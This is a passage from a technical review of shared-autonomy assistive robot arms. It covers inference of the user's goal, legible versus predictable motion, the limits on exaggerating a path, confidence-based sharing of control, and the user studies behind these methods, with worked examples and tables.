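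For example, if the belief in one instruction is 90% and the model then gives 70% to another and 20% to the first, the belief in the first is still 81% after that reading. The other instruction takes the lead only after three such readings in a row. A stray reading therefore does little harm, but the belief is slow to shift when the user really has changed their mind.

Across the test recordings, the rate of wrong switches fell from 3.84% to 1.05%, and accuracy stayed at about 79%. However, the filtered belief was overconfident, which widened the average gap between the robot's confidence and its accuracy from 7.6 to 17.3 percentage points. A likely reason is that the filter counts every image as new evidence, although successive images are nearly identical.

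When goals are open-ended, a program must also recognize different wordings of the same goal, as Fu and colleagues' program does when it groups proposals. Otherwise, a program would mistake a change from "pick up the cup" to "grab the mug" for a new goal.

A model can even give different answers about the same images. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, showed a small model each kitchen clip five times and asked what the person would do next. On one set of clips, the most common top answer was right 16% of the time, and agreement among the runs differed from accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points. This is a concern for CASPER, which treats agreement as confidence. CASPER's task is easier because it chooses from a short list after seeing part of the motion, but runs of the same model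 can still make the same mistake.

Even a correct and stable guess about the user's goal doesn't guarantee useful help. In a study of 12 people by Du, Bowman and Zhang, participants completed 83% of trials under manual control. They completed only 44% when the robot's share of control depended on its confidence about their goal and on how closely its command agreed with theirs. They completed 92% when the share also depended on how consistent the robot's planned movements were, a sign of whether it could do the task.

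### Accepting a goal one wouldn't have named

Suppose the user is steering toward the tissue box and the robot asks, "Shall I pick up the cup?" The user hadn't thought of having a drink but now likes the idea, and one key press would replace a minute of steering, so they say yes.

If the robot offers to fetch a cup and the user says yes, it should fetch the cup. But the user may have been steering toward something else and accepted the cup because it would do. Suppose the robot put the probability of the cup at 60% before asking, everyone who wants the cup accepts, and 30% of those who want something else also accept. After a yes, the probability that the user originally wanted the cup is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83%. A robot that treats the yes as proof would put it at 100%, and would count its guess as correct even if the suggestion had influenced the user's choice.

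CASPER's participants chose their own jars and containers, so a participant could have accepted a different jar from the one they had in mind and still completed the task. The success rate wouldn't show the change.

The error can also carry over into later suggestions. CASPER's later prompts include the steps it has already carried out, and Fu and colleagues' language model uses completed goals to propose new ones. A robot could limit the problem by recording suggested goals that the user accepted separately from goals that the user named or steered to without a suggestion.

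The robot could also reword the question as "The cup, the tissue box or something else?" This wording doesn't single out the cup, and it lets the user reject the whole list. On a sip-and-puff device, a soft puff could mean the cup, a soft sip the tissue box, and a hard puff or sip something else. The question takes longer to hear, and a user who puffs too hard when choosing the cup would reject both objects by mistake, so the robot should repeat the answer before it moves.

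## Legible motion and predictable motion

When the arm moves by itself, the person watching has to infer from part of the motion which object it is heading for, just as the robot has to infer the user's goal. Liu and colleagues use motion to reveal the robot's belief about the user's goal, but the idea of legible motion comes from research on robots that have their own goal and work beside someone who doesn't know that goal.

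### Inferring the goal and expecting the motion

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish legible motion from predictable motion, which earlier work often treated as the same property. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Psychologists study the same two inferences, from action to goal and from goal to action, in people. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a coffee grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee, and someone who knows that the colleague wants coffee expects them to go to the grinder.

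The most legible motion maximizes P(goal | motion), while the most predictable motion maximizes P(motion | goal). In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) explain that the two coincide when efficient motion toward the robot's goal would be very unlikely for any other goal. In a corridor with a goal at each end, for example, driving efficiently toward one end means driving away from the other.

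In the table scene, legibility and predictability conflict. People would expect a robot fetching the tissue box to reach straight for it, but the start of that motion looks much like a reach for the cup. To make its goal clear early, the arm has to swing out to the right, which people would expect less. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort, and take more trouble over a note that someone else has to read.

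### How path costs determine the observer's belief

To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of how an observer infers its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. A cost function C represents what the observer counts as efficient. If they expect the gripper to go straight to the object, for example, C can be the length of the path. The cheapest path is the most predictable one, and costlier paths are exponentially less likely:

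P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

Partway through the motion, the observer has seen only the beginning of the path. For a given goal g, the probability of that beginning is the total weight of all paths to g that start that way, divided by the total weight of all paths to g. Adding up every path is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa replace each total with the weight of the lowest-cost path it includes. This is an approximation unless the cost is quadratic, in which case it changes the result only by a constant that cancels out.

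Let V(x, g) be the cost of the cheapest path from position x to goal g. Then

P(path so far | g) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V(now, g)) / exp(−V(start, g))

Bayes' rule multiplies this by P(g), the observer's initial probability for the goal. The cost of the path so far is the same number whatever the goal, so it cancels out, leaving

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(V(start, g) − V(now, g))

The exponent is the robot's progress toward g, measured as the drop in the remaining cost. If the goals start out equally likely, the observer favors the one the robot has made the most progress toward.

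### A path that is 8% longer

Suppose a gripper starts at (0, 0) and two objects are at (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The robot is reaching for the one on the right. The cost is path length, and the observer initially considers the two objects equally likely.

On the direct path, the gripper passes through (1/3, 1). From there, it is 2.11 units from the object on the right and 2.40 from the one on the left. Both were 3.16 units away at the start, so the robot has made 1.05 units of progress toward the right-hand object and 0.76 toward the left-hand one. The observer's probability for the right-hand object is

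exp(1.05) / (exp(1.05) + exp(0.76)) = 57%

On an exaggerated path, the gripper moves diagonally to (1, 1), then straight up to the object. At (1, 1), it is 1.16 units closer to the right-hand object but only 0.33 closer to the other, which raises the probability to 70%. The whole path is 3.41 units long instead of 3.16, an increase of 8%.

If the robot moves at a steady speed and both trips take the same time, the probability of the correct object develops as follows.

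| Share of the trip completed | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 55% | 61% |
| 50% | 63% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% | 79% |
| 100% | 88% | 88% |

The figures depend on the unit of length, which has the same effect as β in the user model. Doubling the number of units in every distance would raise the 57% to 64% and the 70% to 84%. The unit also explains why the probability is only 88% when the gripper reaches the object, even though a real observer would have no doubt by then.

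### Scoring and optimizing a whole path

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability of the correct goal g* over the whole trip:

legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the weight f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the trip. Probability gained early then counts for more than probability gained near the end, when the goal is becoming obvious anyway. With this weight, the direct path in the example scores 0.59 and the exaggerated one 0.64.

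To find a high-scoring path, the program starts with the most efficient path, represented as a series of waypoints. It calculates how shifting each waypoint slightly would change the score, moves the waypoints in the direction that raises it, and repeats. A smoothing term spreads each shift over the neighboring waypoints, so the path bends without kinks. The optimization alone produces the bend away from the other object, without anyone programming the robot to exaggerate. Animators have long used exaggeration for the same purpose.

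The closer together the goals are, the less the direct path distinguishes them and the more the robot has to exaggerate the bend in its path. Observers expect the arm to keep well clear of obstacles, but in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples the optimizer pushes the path much closer to one, because passing on that side makes the goal clearer. The optimizer can also settle on a path that no small change would improve, even though a very different path would score higher, so the result depends on the path it starts with.

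### Why exaggeration needs a limit

In a scene with two goals, the optimizer may never reach a maximum. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, for a cost based on squared speed, shifting any waypoint further in the direction from the other goal to the robot's goal always raises the legibility score.

Path length produces similar behavior in the worked example. If the gripper goes to (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), the probability of the right-hand object at that point rises to 84%, but the path is 89% longer than the direct one. At (10, 1) the probability is 88%, and the path is six times as long as the direct one.

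Someone who saw the gripper travel ten units sideways would probably think the robot was broken or going somewhere else. The model can't represent either possibility because, like the robot whose goal list lacks the glasses, it includes only the listed goals. The cost of the path so far also cancels out, so even a very inefficient detour doesn't count against any of those goals.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, introduced a limit on how unpredictable the path may become, which they call a trust region. The optimizer may consider only paths for which

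C(path) ≤ limit

While the path's cost is below the limit, the optimization runs as before. Once the cost reaches the limit, the program removes the part of each step that would raise it and corrects any small overshoot. The path can still change shape to become more legible, as long as its cost doesn't rise. In the example, a limit of 3.42 would allow the path through (1, 1) but rule out the one through (3, 1), which has a cost of 5.99.

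The limit keeps the optimizer away from paths for which the model is wrong, but it doesn't correct the model. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the limit from users or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is.

For a goal with others on both sides, exaggeration doesn't help even within the limit. Suppose there is a third object at (0, 3), between the other two, and the robot is reaching for it. If the gripper goes straight up to (0, 1), the probability of the middle object is 35%, slightly above the initial 33%. If it swings out to (0.5, 1), that probability falls to 34% and the right-hand object becomes the most likely, at 40%. Swinging left favors the left-hand object in the same way. The most legible path is therefore the direct one, although it makes the goal only slightly clearer.

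### Testing the definitions on video

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human reached toward one of two objects that stood close together. The human's head was out of the frame so that viewers couldn't use gaze as a clue. For each character, the researchers prepared one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. HERB's predictable path, for example, scored 0.63 for legibility, and its legible path scored 0.67.

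Separate groups tested the two properties. To measure legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable paths 5.73, while someone who guessed at a random moment would average 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation in scores. The effect was weakest for the human character, where viewers usually guessed correctly but took longer to answer.

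To measure predictability, the researchers told people the goal, had them draw the path they expected, and then asked them to rate on a 7-point scale how well the video matched it. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher overall, again a small effect. The result held for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa say it also held for the human, but the p-value they print is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.

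It did not hold for HERB. People rated HERB's legible path as at least as close to their expectations as its predictable one, and many of their drawings looked more like the legible path than a straight line. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people with no technical background how they would expect HERB to reach for the object. All five described different motions or gave different reasons:

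- One thought that HERB's hand was so big that it would approach from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- One also expected an approach from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- One expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments.
- One expected it to grasp the bottle from above.
- One thought it would push against the other object for support.

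The cost function was wrong for HERB, and there might not be a single better one if observers expect different things. This also affects legibility, because the observer model uses the same cost function to infer the goal. HERB's legible path still helped people identify the goal sooner. A bend away from the wrong object may indicate the goal to observers with many different ideas of how a robot should move.

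The study shows that the two properties can conflict in practice, but not how often they do, because it used one pair of paths for each character, in a scene the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous.

### Testing the limit

For the second study, Dragan and Srinivasa generated seven paths for the dot. One was the lowest-cost path, with no exaggeration, and the others had cost limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The 320 participants each watched one path in a slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they recognized the goal. After removing incomplete data and people who failed an attention check, Dragan and Srinivasa had 297 usable responses.

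The limit explained about 20% of the variation in legibility, a significant effect and a much larger one than the choice of path had in the first study. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the most predictable path, and the average score was highest at 40. The score didn't fall significantly even at 320, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall once the path became too strange.

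The distribution of the answers suggested a reason. At 320, people tended either to stop the video almost immediately or to wait until the end. Those who stopped it early never saw the strange middle part of the path, so their answers couldn't show whether it would have confused them.

The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, who had to watch the first half of a path before answering. They guessed the goal, rated their confidence and rated how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither object. Confidence, counted as negative when the guess was wrong, was higher with an exaggeration limit of 40 than with no exaggeration or a limit of 320. Belief in "neither" was significantly stronger with a limit of 320 than with a limit of 40.

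The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people comes from the follow-up, which the researchers designed after their original measure failed to show this. Their explanation for that failure is plausible, and the belief in "neither" is what one would expect if the model fails because it lacks that option. The best value of 40 applies only to this dot, scene and cost function, so a robot arm would need its own tests.

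### Working next to the robot

A person working with a robot has to act on what they infer from its motion, while someone watching a video has no other task. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes a study in which 18 people prepared orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several colored cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion, and motion from an ordinary planner that only avoids collisions.

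When the cups stood close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because the direct path already made the goal clear. Ordinary planned motion was much worse than either, partly because the planner produces different paths at random and Dragan used the least legible of a small set.

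The task did not take significantly less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. Some participants identified the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable of the two. Some called it natural or direct, and some said the predictable motion started toward the wrong cup, although it didn't. Dragan thinks that when motion makes a task easier, people come to think they would have expected it. In a separate follow-up where people only watched and had already seen an example of predictable motion, 70% recognized the predictable motion as more predictable. Ratings given after working with a robot may therefore measure how useful the motion was more than how well it matched expectations.

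### How well the scores match people's guesses

A path can have a high legibility score and still be hard for people to read. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten legibility scores from six papers with people's guesses. It used hand-designed paths so that no score had the advantage of being tested on its own best path.

In their first test, 640 people watched videos of a real arm reaching for one of three objects. Each person saw a single path, stopped at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and guessed the goal each time. The correlations between the scores and the share of correct guesses were mostly around 0.5 in size, but they were negative for all the scores designed as rewards, meaning that those scores were higher where people guessed worse. Wallkotter and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for path length in those scores. People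 usually guess better the more of a path they have seen, but the penalty also grows as the arm moves. The same pattern could make other scores look better than they are, since a score that simply rises during the motion would show a positive correlation.

In the second test, 102 people saw the first half of two simulated paths from one of three camera angles. Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with the guesses, because it rated the straighter path as more legible and people found the other one easier to read. With only two paths, one wrong ranking is enough to produce a negative correlation, so the test is weak evidence against the score in general.

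The more useful finding is that the camera angle changed how well people guessed, since most of the scores don't include it. An observer looking along the table from the right would see a bend to the right mainly as motion toward them, which is harder to notice than motion across their view. A robot could account for this if it had the observer's position, and one of the ten scores does so by projecting the path onto the observer's view before calculating the probabilities.

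Clutter also makes a robot's goal harder to guess. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for objects in two setups, one with five objects side by side and one with 20 crowded together. The robot paused partway, and participants ranked the five objects they thought were its most likely targets. Their guesses were much further from the correct object in the cluttered setup. Some of this is because there were more objects to confuse, but it also fits the geometry of the middle goal, since most objects in a crowd have neighbors on several sides.

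Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues also compared two ways of planning legible motion. An established method keeps the gripper high until it is above the target, while their own treats all non-target objects as sources of repulsion and steers around them. The methods performed about equally well with five objects, but the new one was significantly better with 20. Many participants still found its sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother or straighter motion.

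### Setting the degree of legibility

If exaggeration helps in some scenes and only adds time in others, a robot should be able to adjust it. Two recent systems do this with diffusion models, which learn from example paths and generate new ones by refining random noise step by step.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) give a diffusion model a start, a goal and a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the model generates a path that makes the goal as clear as possible. At −1, it generates an ambiguous path, which they suggest could be useful against an opponent. They label 0 as predictable.

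The training data consisted of many generated curves from the start to the goal. Each curve was scored by how close its points were to the correct goal compared with the alternatives, with more weight on early points. The curves were then ranked, and each rank was converted to a number from −1 to 1. One diffusion model learned to generate a path for a given number, and another learned to turn the path into robot actions.

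In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the robot always reached its target, and the score changed smoothly as the requested number increased. At 1, the paths were about as legible as those of an earlier diffusion method that generates only highly legible motion. But the number is a rank within a collection of curves, with 0 as the middle. Predictable motion requires the most efficient curve, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the middle curve is the most efficient. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between, say, 0.5 and 0.8.

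Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, present a program that chooses when a robot should exaggerate its motion. The program draws an ellipse around the route from the robot to its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the program treats the scene as ambiguous and uses a module trained on the 20% most legible example paths. Otherwise, it uses one trained on the 20% most efficient paths.

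In a simulated task with two blocks, they compared this with a standard diffusion model and with their own reconstruction of the earlier method that always exaggerates. The scores below are averages on a scale set by the training paths. Higher separation means the robot stayed further from the wrong block, especially early on, and higher efficiency means a shorter path.

| Method | Separation, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
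|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Always exaggerates | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Exaggerates when ambiguous | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the adaptive method produces somewhat less separation but much shorter paths, and it is the most efficient of the three when the goal is already clear. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a separation of 0.70 is enough for observers. Distance from the wrong block is also a rough measure of legibility, since it would keep rising if the gripper swung ten units to the side.

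Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran the method on a real arm, where it took about five seconds to generate a motion. That delay may be acceptable before the robot fetches something by itself, but it is far too slow for an arm that must respond to each push of a joystick.

### Which intention to show, and to whom

Legible motion can also communicate the wrong information. Goyal and colleagues studied this in a hallway two metres wide, where a person walked back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always drove the opposite way, so the two repeatedly met head-on. The walker mainly needs to know which side the robot will pass on.

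In the first study, 45 people each encountered all five versions of the robot's controller. One version made the robot's destination clear. Three signaled a passing side by steering toward it early. Of these, one used a side picked at random before the trial, one chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and one reinforced whichever side was emerging from the person's and the robot's movements. The fifth only avoided collisions and drove to its destination.

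| What the motion signals | Rated competence (1 to 9) | Safe passing distance assured before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side emerging from both movements | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Side the person is less likely to take | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Side fixed at random | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

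The second number in each row is how long before their closest point the person and the robot were already on course to pass at least 80 centimetres apart. All three versions that signaled a side did significantly better on this measure than the other two, and people changed speed less abruptly around them. People rated only the two versions that adapted to the person as significantly more competent than the controller that signaled nothing.

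Signaling the destination did poorly, as the theory predicts for a corridor, where the efficient path already makes the destination clear. Participants also knew where the robot was going, because it always went to the other end, so legible motion gave them no new information about the destination. Because the robot kept to a straight course, participants had to do most of the avoiding.

It is less clear how much of the benefit of signaling a side comes from legibility. A robot that steers to one side early shows the person where it will pass, but it also gets out of the way. Either effect would lengthen the time in the table, and the robot's larger share of the avoidance suggests that getting out of the way contributed. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers didn't differ significantly between the five versions. The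 question fits the destination better than the passing side, so it may have missed a difference in what people understood. They added the timing and avoidance measures after this rating had shown no significant difference.

Walkers in the study tended to pass on the same side by convention, so a robot could do well just by following that convention. The version with the random side helps rule out this explanation. In that version, the robot and the person passed on the conventional side in only 51% of encounters, compared with 81% when the robot signaled its destination, yet they still settled on a safe course earlier.

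For the second study, 45 other people did the same walking task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Most models of legible motion assume an attentive observer. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number λ that divides the cost:

P(g | motion) ∝ exp(−C(motion, g) / λ)

The larger λ is, the closer the observer's belief stays to even. If λ is 3 instead of 1 in the two-object example, the observer is only 52% sure of the robot's goal at (1/3, 1) on the direct path, where an attentive observer is 57% sure. The inattentive observer reaches 57% at (1, 1) on the exaggerated path. A distracted person would therefore need more exaggeration to reach the same confidence, although the cost limit may not allow it.

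The study compared the two adaptive controllers with the one that signaled nothing. Participants' ratings of the three didn't differ significantly, but participants changed speed significantly less abruptly when the robot reinforced the emerging side than when it signaled nothing. Both adaptive controllers also put the robot and participant on a safe course earlier. The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no significant difference between the two groups. They also didn't vary λ in the controllers, so they haven't tested whether a robot should exaggerate more for someone who is looking at a phone.

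## Assistance that shows which goal the robot has inferred

The hallway robot had its own destination, and nobody it met could say that the destination was wrong. An arm in shared autonomy has no goal of its own, so its motion can only show the goal it has inferred for the user, which may be wrong. The user knows which object they want, so they only need to see whether the arm is heading for it, rather than work out which of several objects it is heading for. If the arm is heading for the wrong one, they can correct it with the joystick.

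Liu and colleagues build their method on this distinction. They use the direction of the arm's motion to signal the inferred goal and the robot's share of control to signal how confident the robot is in that inference.

### Choosing a direction that gives the goal away

A robot that moves by itself can optimize its whole path in advance. In shared autonomy, the user's next input may take the gripper somewhere else, so Liu and colleagues score one step at a time. They treat the robot's movement as if a user had made it, and use the user model to calculate how much more likely it would be under the inferred goal g* than under the goal most easily confused with it.

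legibility(a) = log P(a | s, g*) − log max P(a | s, g)

Here a is the movement the robot is considering, and the maximum runs over all the other goals. A score of zero means that the movement fits some other goal equally well. The robot then chooses the movement with the highest value of

w × legibility(a) − (distance to g* after the movement)

With w = 0, this is ordinary assistance toward the inferred goal. To keep the calculation fast enough for live control, the program tries only full-speed movements in directions within a cone around the straight line to the goal.

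In the table scene, suppose the robot has inferred that the tissue box is the goal, w is 1, β is still 3, and each step is one unit long. Progress toward the tissue box can replace the distance term, because the two differ only by a constant.

| Direction of the step | Times likelier for the tissue box than the cup | Legibility | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
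| 10° right, directly at the tissue box | 1.2 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 30° right | 1.7 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| 51° right | 2.2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| 70° right | 2.7 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.48 |

A step directly at the tissue box is only 1.2 times as likely for someone who wants the tissues as for someone who wants the cup. The best step points 51 degrees to the right and loses a quarter of the possible progress. With two goals, the formula moves the robot toward the inferred goal and away from the other. The effort penalty in Liu and colleagues' user model is the same for both goals, so it cancels out.

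As w grows, the best direction approaches 90 degrees, where the gripper would move sideways and barely approach the goal. The cone prevents this, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's cost limit does for whole paths. For example, if the robot moves alone and always heads within 30 degrees of the direct line to the goal, its path is at most about 15% longer than a straight one.

The robot needs to exaggerate its motion less and less as the gripper approaches the objects and the angle between them from the gripper's position grows. Once that angle reaches 90 degrees, a step straight toward the tissue box is 20 times as likely if the goal is the tissue box as if it is the cup.

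### Who has how much control

Liu and colleagues set the user's share of control by this rule:

user's share = 0.6 − 0.4 × C × D

C = (b − 0.6) / 0.4

D = (0.8 − d) / 0.7

Here b is the robot's belief in the inferred goal, and d is the distance to that goal as a fraction of the size of the workspace. The program limits C and D to values between 0 and 1. With a belief of 0.8 and a distance of 0.45, both are 0.5, so the user keeps 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 50%, of the control. When the robot is certain and close to the goal, the user keeps 20%. The robot has 40% of the control even when it cannot tell which goal the user wants, although Liu and colleagues describe this starting level as full user control.

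The rule gives the robot the least control far from the goal, where the directions to the objects are most alike. Liu and colleagues reason that telling goals apart matters most near the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's score instead gives the most weight to the beginning of the motion, and the angles in the table scene support that weighting.

The user's own steering also weakens the signal. If the user holds the joystick forward with 60% of the control and the robot steers 51 degrees to the right with the other 40%, the blended motion runs 20 degrees to the right. After 10 centimetres of travel, the gripper is 3.4 centimetres off the centre line, compared with 0.7 centimetres under ordinary assistance with the same split of control. A person watching from a wheelchair is much more likely to notice the larger shift.

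If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes full control. A user who sees the arm heading for the right object can therefore leave the rest to the robot. But the rule applies however confident the robot is, so a user who stops to think while the robot's belief is split evenly also hands over full control. The user can at least take control back by giving another command, which Gopinath and colleagues' turn-taking protocol didn't allow.

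### Two studies with two close targets

In the first study, 20 people used a game controller to steer a circle across a screen toward one of two targets. The targets were 36 pixels apart and about 550 pixels from the start, so their directions differed by only about 2 degrees. Each person did five trials at each of three settings, w = 0, 5 and 10, without knowing which setting was in use. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants reported whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. They later did one more trial at each setting and rated it from 1 to 10.

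| Measure | w = 0 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Legible motion also cut joystick input by about 47%, and the two legible settings didn't differ significantly on this measure. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive, which explains why the collaboration rating stopped rising while intuitiveness went up.

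The 54% at w = 0 is close to chance, which is almost inevitable with this layout because the two targets are still only about 4 degrees apart halfway along a direct path. The study shows that exaggeration works when ordinary assistance gives people almost no information about the robot's goal. The gain would be smaller on a table where the objects are further apart.

In the second study, 15 people steered a real six-axis arm toward one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Each did five trials with w = 0 and five with w = 1, in random order and with randomly assigned targets. Average ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration. Effort, measured as the average strength of the joystick input, fell by 27%. Trials took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The test statistic implies that each participant was slower on average with legible motion.

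Because the legible trials lasted longer, total pushing fell by less than 27%. Multiplying average effort by average duration gives a reduction of roughly 18%. That would still help someone who tires easily, and many people would accept an extra 1.2 seconds for it.

Liu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.93 between the two ratings and concluded that good collaboration depends mainly on perceived understanding. But participants gave both ratings together after each trial, so anyone who simply liked a trial would have rated it highly on both.

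For safety, the researchers didn't stop the real arm to ask people which box they thought it was heading for, so the evidence that legible motion reveals the inferred goal comes from the simulation. The experiment with the real arm showed only that people pushed less with legible motion and liked it more.

Each study used two goals. As with whole paths, exaggeration wouldn't help with a goal that has neighbors on both sides. Liu and colleagues also leave open what happens when one object stands behind another. The two objects then lie in the same direction, so every step fits both about equally well and the formula gives the robot no reason to prefer one step over another.

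### When the robot is confident and wrong

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident in the wrong goal. They note that legible, high-authority help could make a mistake more visible and harder for the user to ignore.

The question "Did the robot understand your intention?" can't fill this gap, because it measures whether people feel understood. Someone who said yes while the arm was heading for the wrong target would have raised the score. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the robot inferred the participant's actual target. Participants answered no in only 5 of the 200 trials with legible motion, so either the robot was rarely wrong or people rarely noticed when it was. To find out whether legible motion helps people catch errors, researchers would have to deliberately make the robot infer the wrong goal and measure how quickly people correct it.

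Legible assistance might make the robot's errors easier to see but harder to correct. Suppose the user wants the tissues, but the robot assigns a 95% probability to the cup, and the gripper is 0.3 of the workspace away from the cup. The user's share of control is then 35%. If the objects are still 20 degrees apart, ordinary assistance pulls the gripper only slightly to the left, and the user can overcome it by pushing the stick fully to the right. Legible assistance aims 51 degrees to the left, which pulls the gripper toward the cup even against a full push to the right.

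The drift wouldn't last long in this example because each push to the right multiplies the odds in favor of the tissue box by 2.8. Three pushes would put the tissue box ahead, and the pull would reverse. But Liu and colleagues' update has no term for a change of goal, so the more input the user has given toward the first goal, the more they need to reverse the robot's belief, as Aronson and Short showed. A user who changes their mind late in the trip could have to push many times against a robot that is moving emphatically the wrong way, and some would probably settle for the cup.

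In a small study in Dragan's thesis, eight students controlled a robot arm with their body movements and had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the correct goal. In the other half, they deliberately had it assume that the user wanted the closer object until the user moved clearly toward the other. Each person tried a timid mode, in which the robot never took over completely, and an aggressive mode, in which it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

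The aggressive mode was significantly slower when the robot was wrong, but faster for every participant when the robot was right and the task was hard. From these times, Dragan estimates that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Some participants followed the arm in aggressive mode without realizing that they were no longer in control. One comment was that help is good "if you can tell that [the robot] is doing the right thing".

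*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a harder case. The user's target wasn't on the robot's list of objects but stood between two that were. The robot was always highly confident in one of the wrong objects, and it alternated between them while the user tried to steer to the middle. One participant said it was "stuck in an infinite loop!" People did significantly better without assistance. Legible motion would have made the robot's mistake more obvious, but the user would still have had no way to indicate the right object.

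### Motion that teaches people how to steer

Liu and colleagues present their work as the first to bring legibility into shared autonomy. However, *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) had already used a very similar formula for a different purpose. Its aim was to teach people, through the arm's motion, how to give clearer input.

Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of a notepad with a marker right next to it. A new user pushes the joystick straight at the notepad, which hardly distinguishes it from the marker. Someone who understood how the robot interprets input would push toward the side of the notepad away from the marker. Jonnavittula and Losey call this interpretation a convention, because other mappings from inputs to goals would work just as well if the user and the robot both knew them.

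At each step, the robot finds the goal it considers most likely and picks the movement that maximizes

P(a | s, g*) / Σ P(a | s, g)

subject to a limit ε on how much worse the movement may be for reaching g* than the best one. With two goals, this ranks movements in exactly the same order as Liu and colleagues' legibility score. With more goals, the sum counts every alternative, while Liu and colleagues count only the most confusable one. In the study, ε started at 0.04 and shrank to zero as the arm neared the goal, so the exaggeration came early, when it was most useful.

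Jonnavittula and Losey also give a theoretical reason to expect faster learning. When people have to discover the convention by trial and error, the expected number of wrong inputs grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. It stays constant if the robot demonstrates the convention, assuming that people copy the robot.

To test this, 27 people used a physical robot arm to reach for a soup can or a notepad. The first group had ordinary assistance, the second had the same assistance and also read descriptions of the convention, and the third had a robot that exaggerated its motion. An attempt counted as successful if the person finished the intended task with fewer joystick inputs than the average participant. The third group was significantly more successful than the first in all three arrangements of the objects, and more successful than the second in two.

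Eight of the nine people with the exaggerating robot adapted after one or two attempts. The ninth found its interventions confusing and pushed the opposite way to cancel them. When participants steered to objects in a new arrangement without help, their input became only 2% to 4% clearer, whichever group they had been in. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that people may have seen no reason to exaggerate for a robot that was only following their commands.

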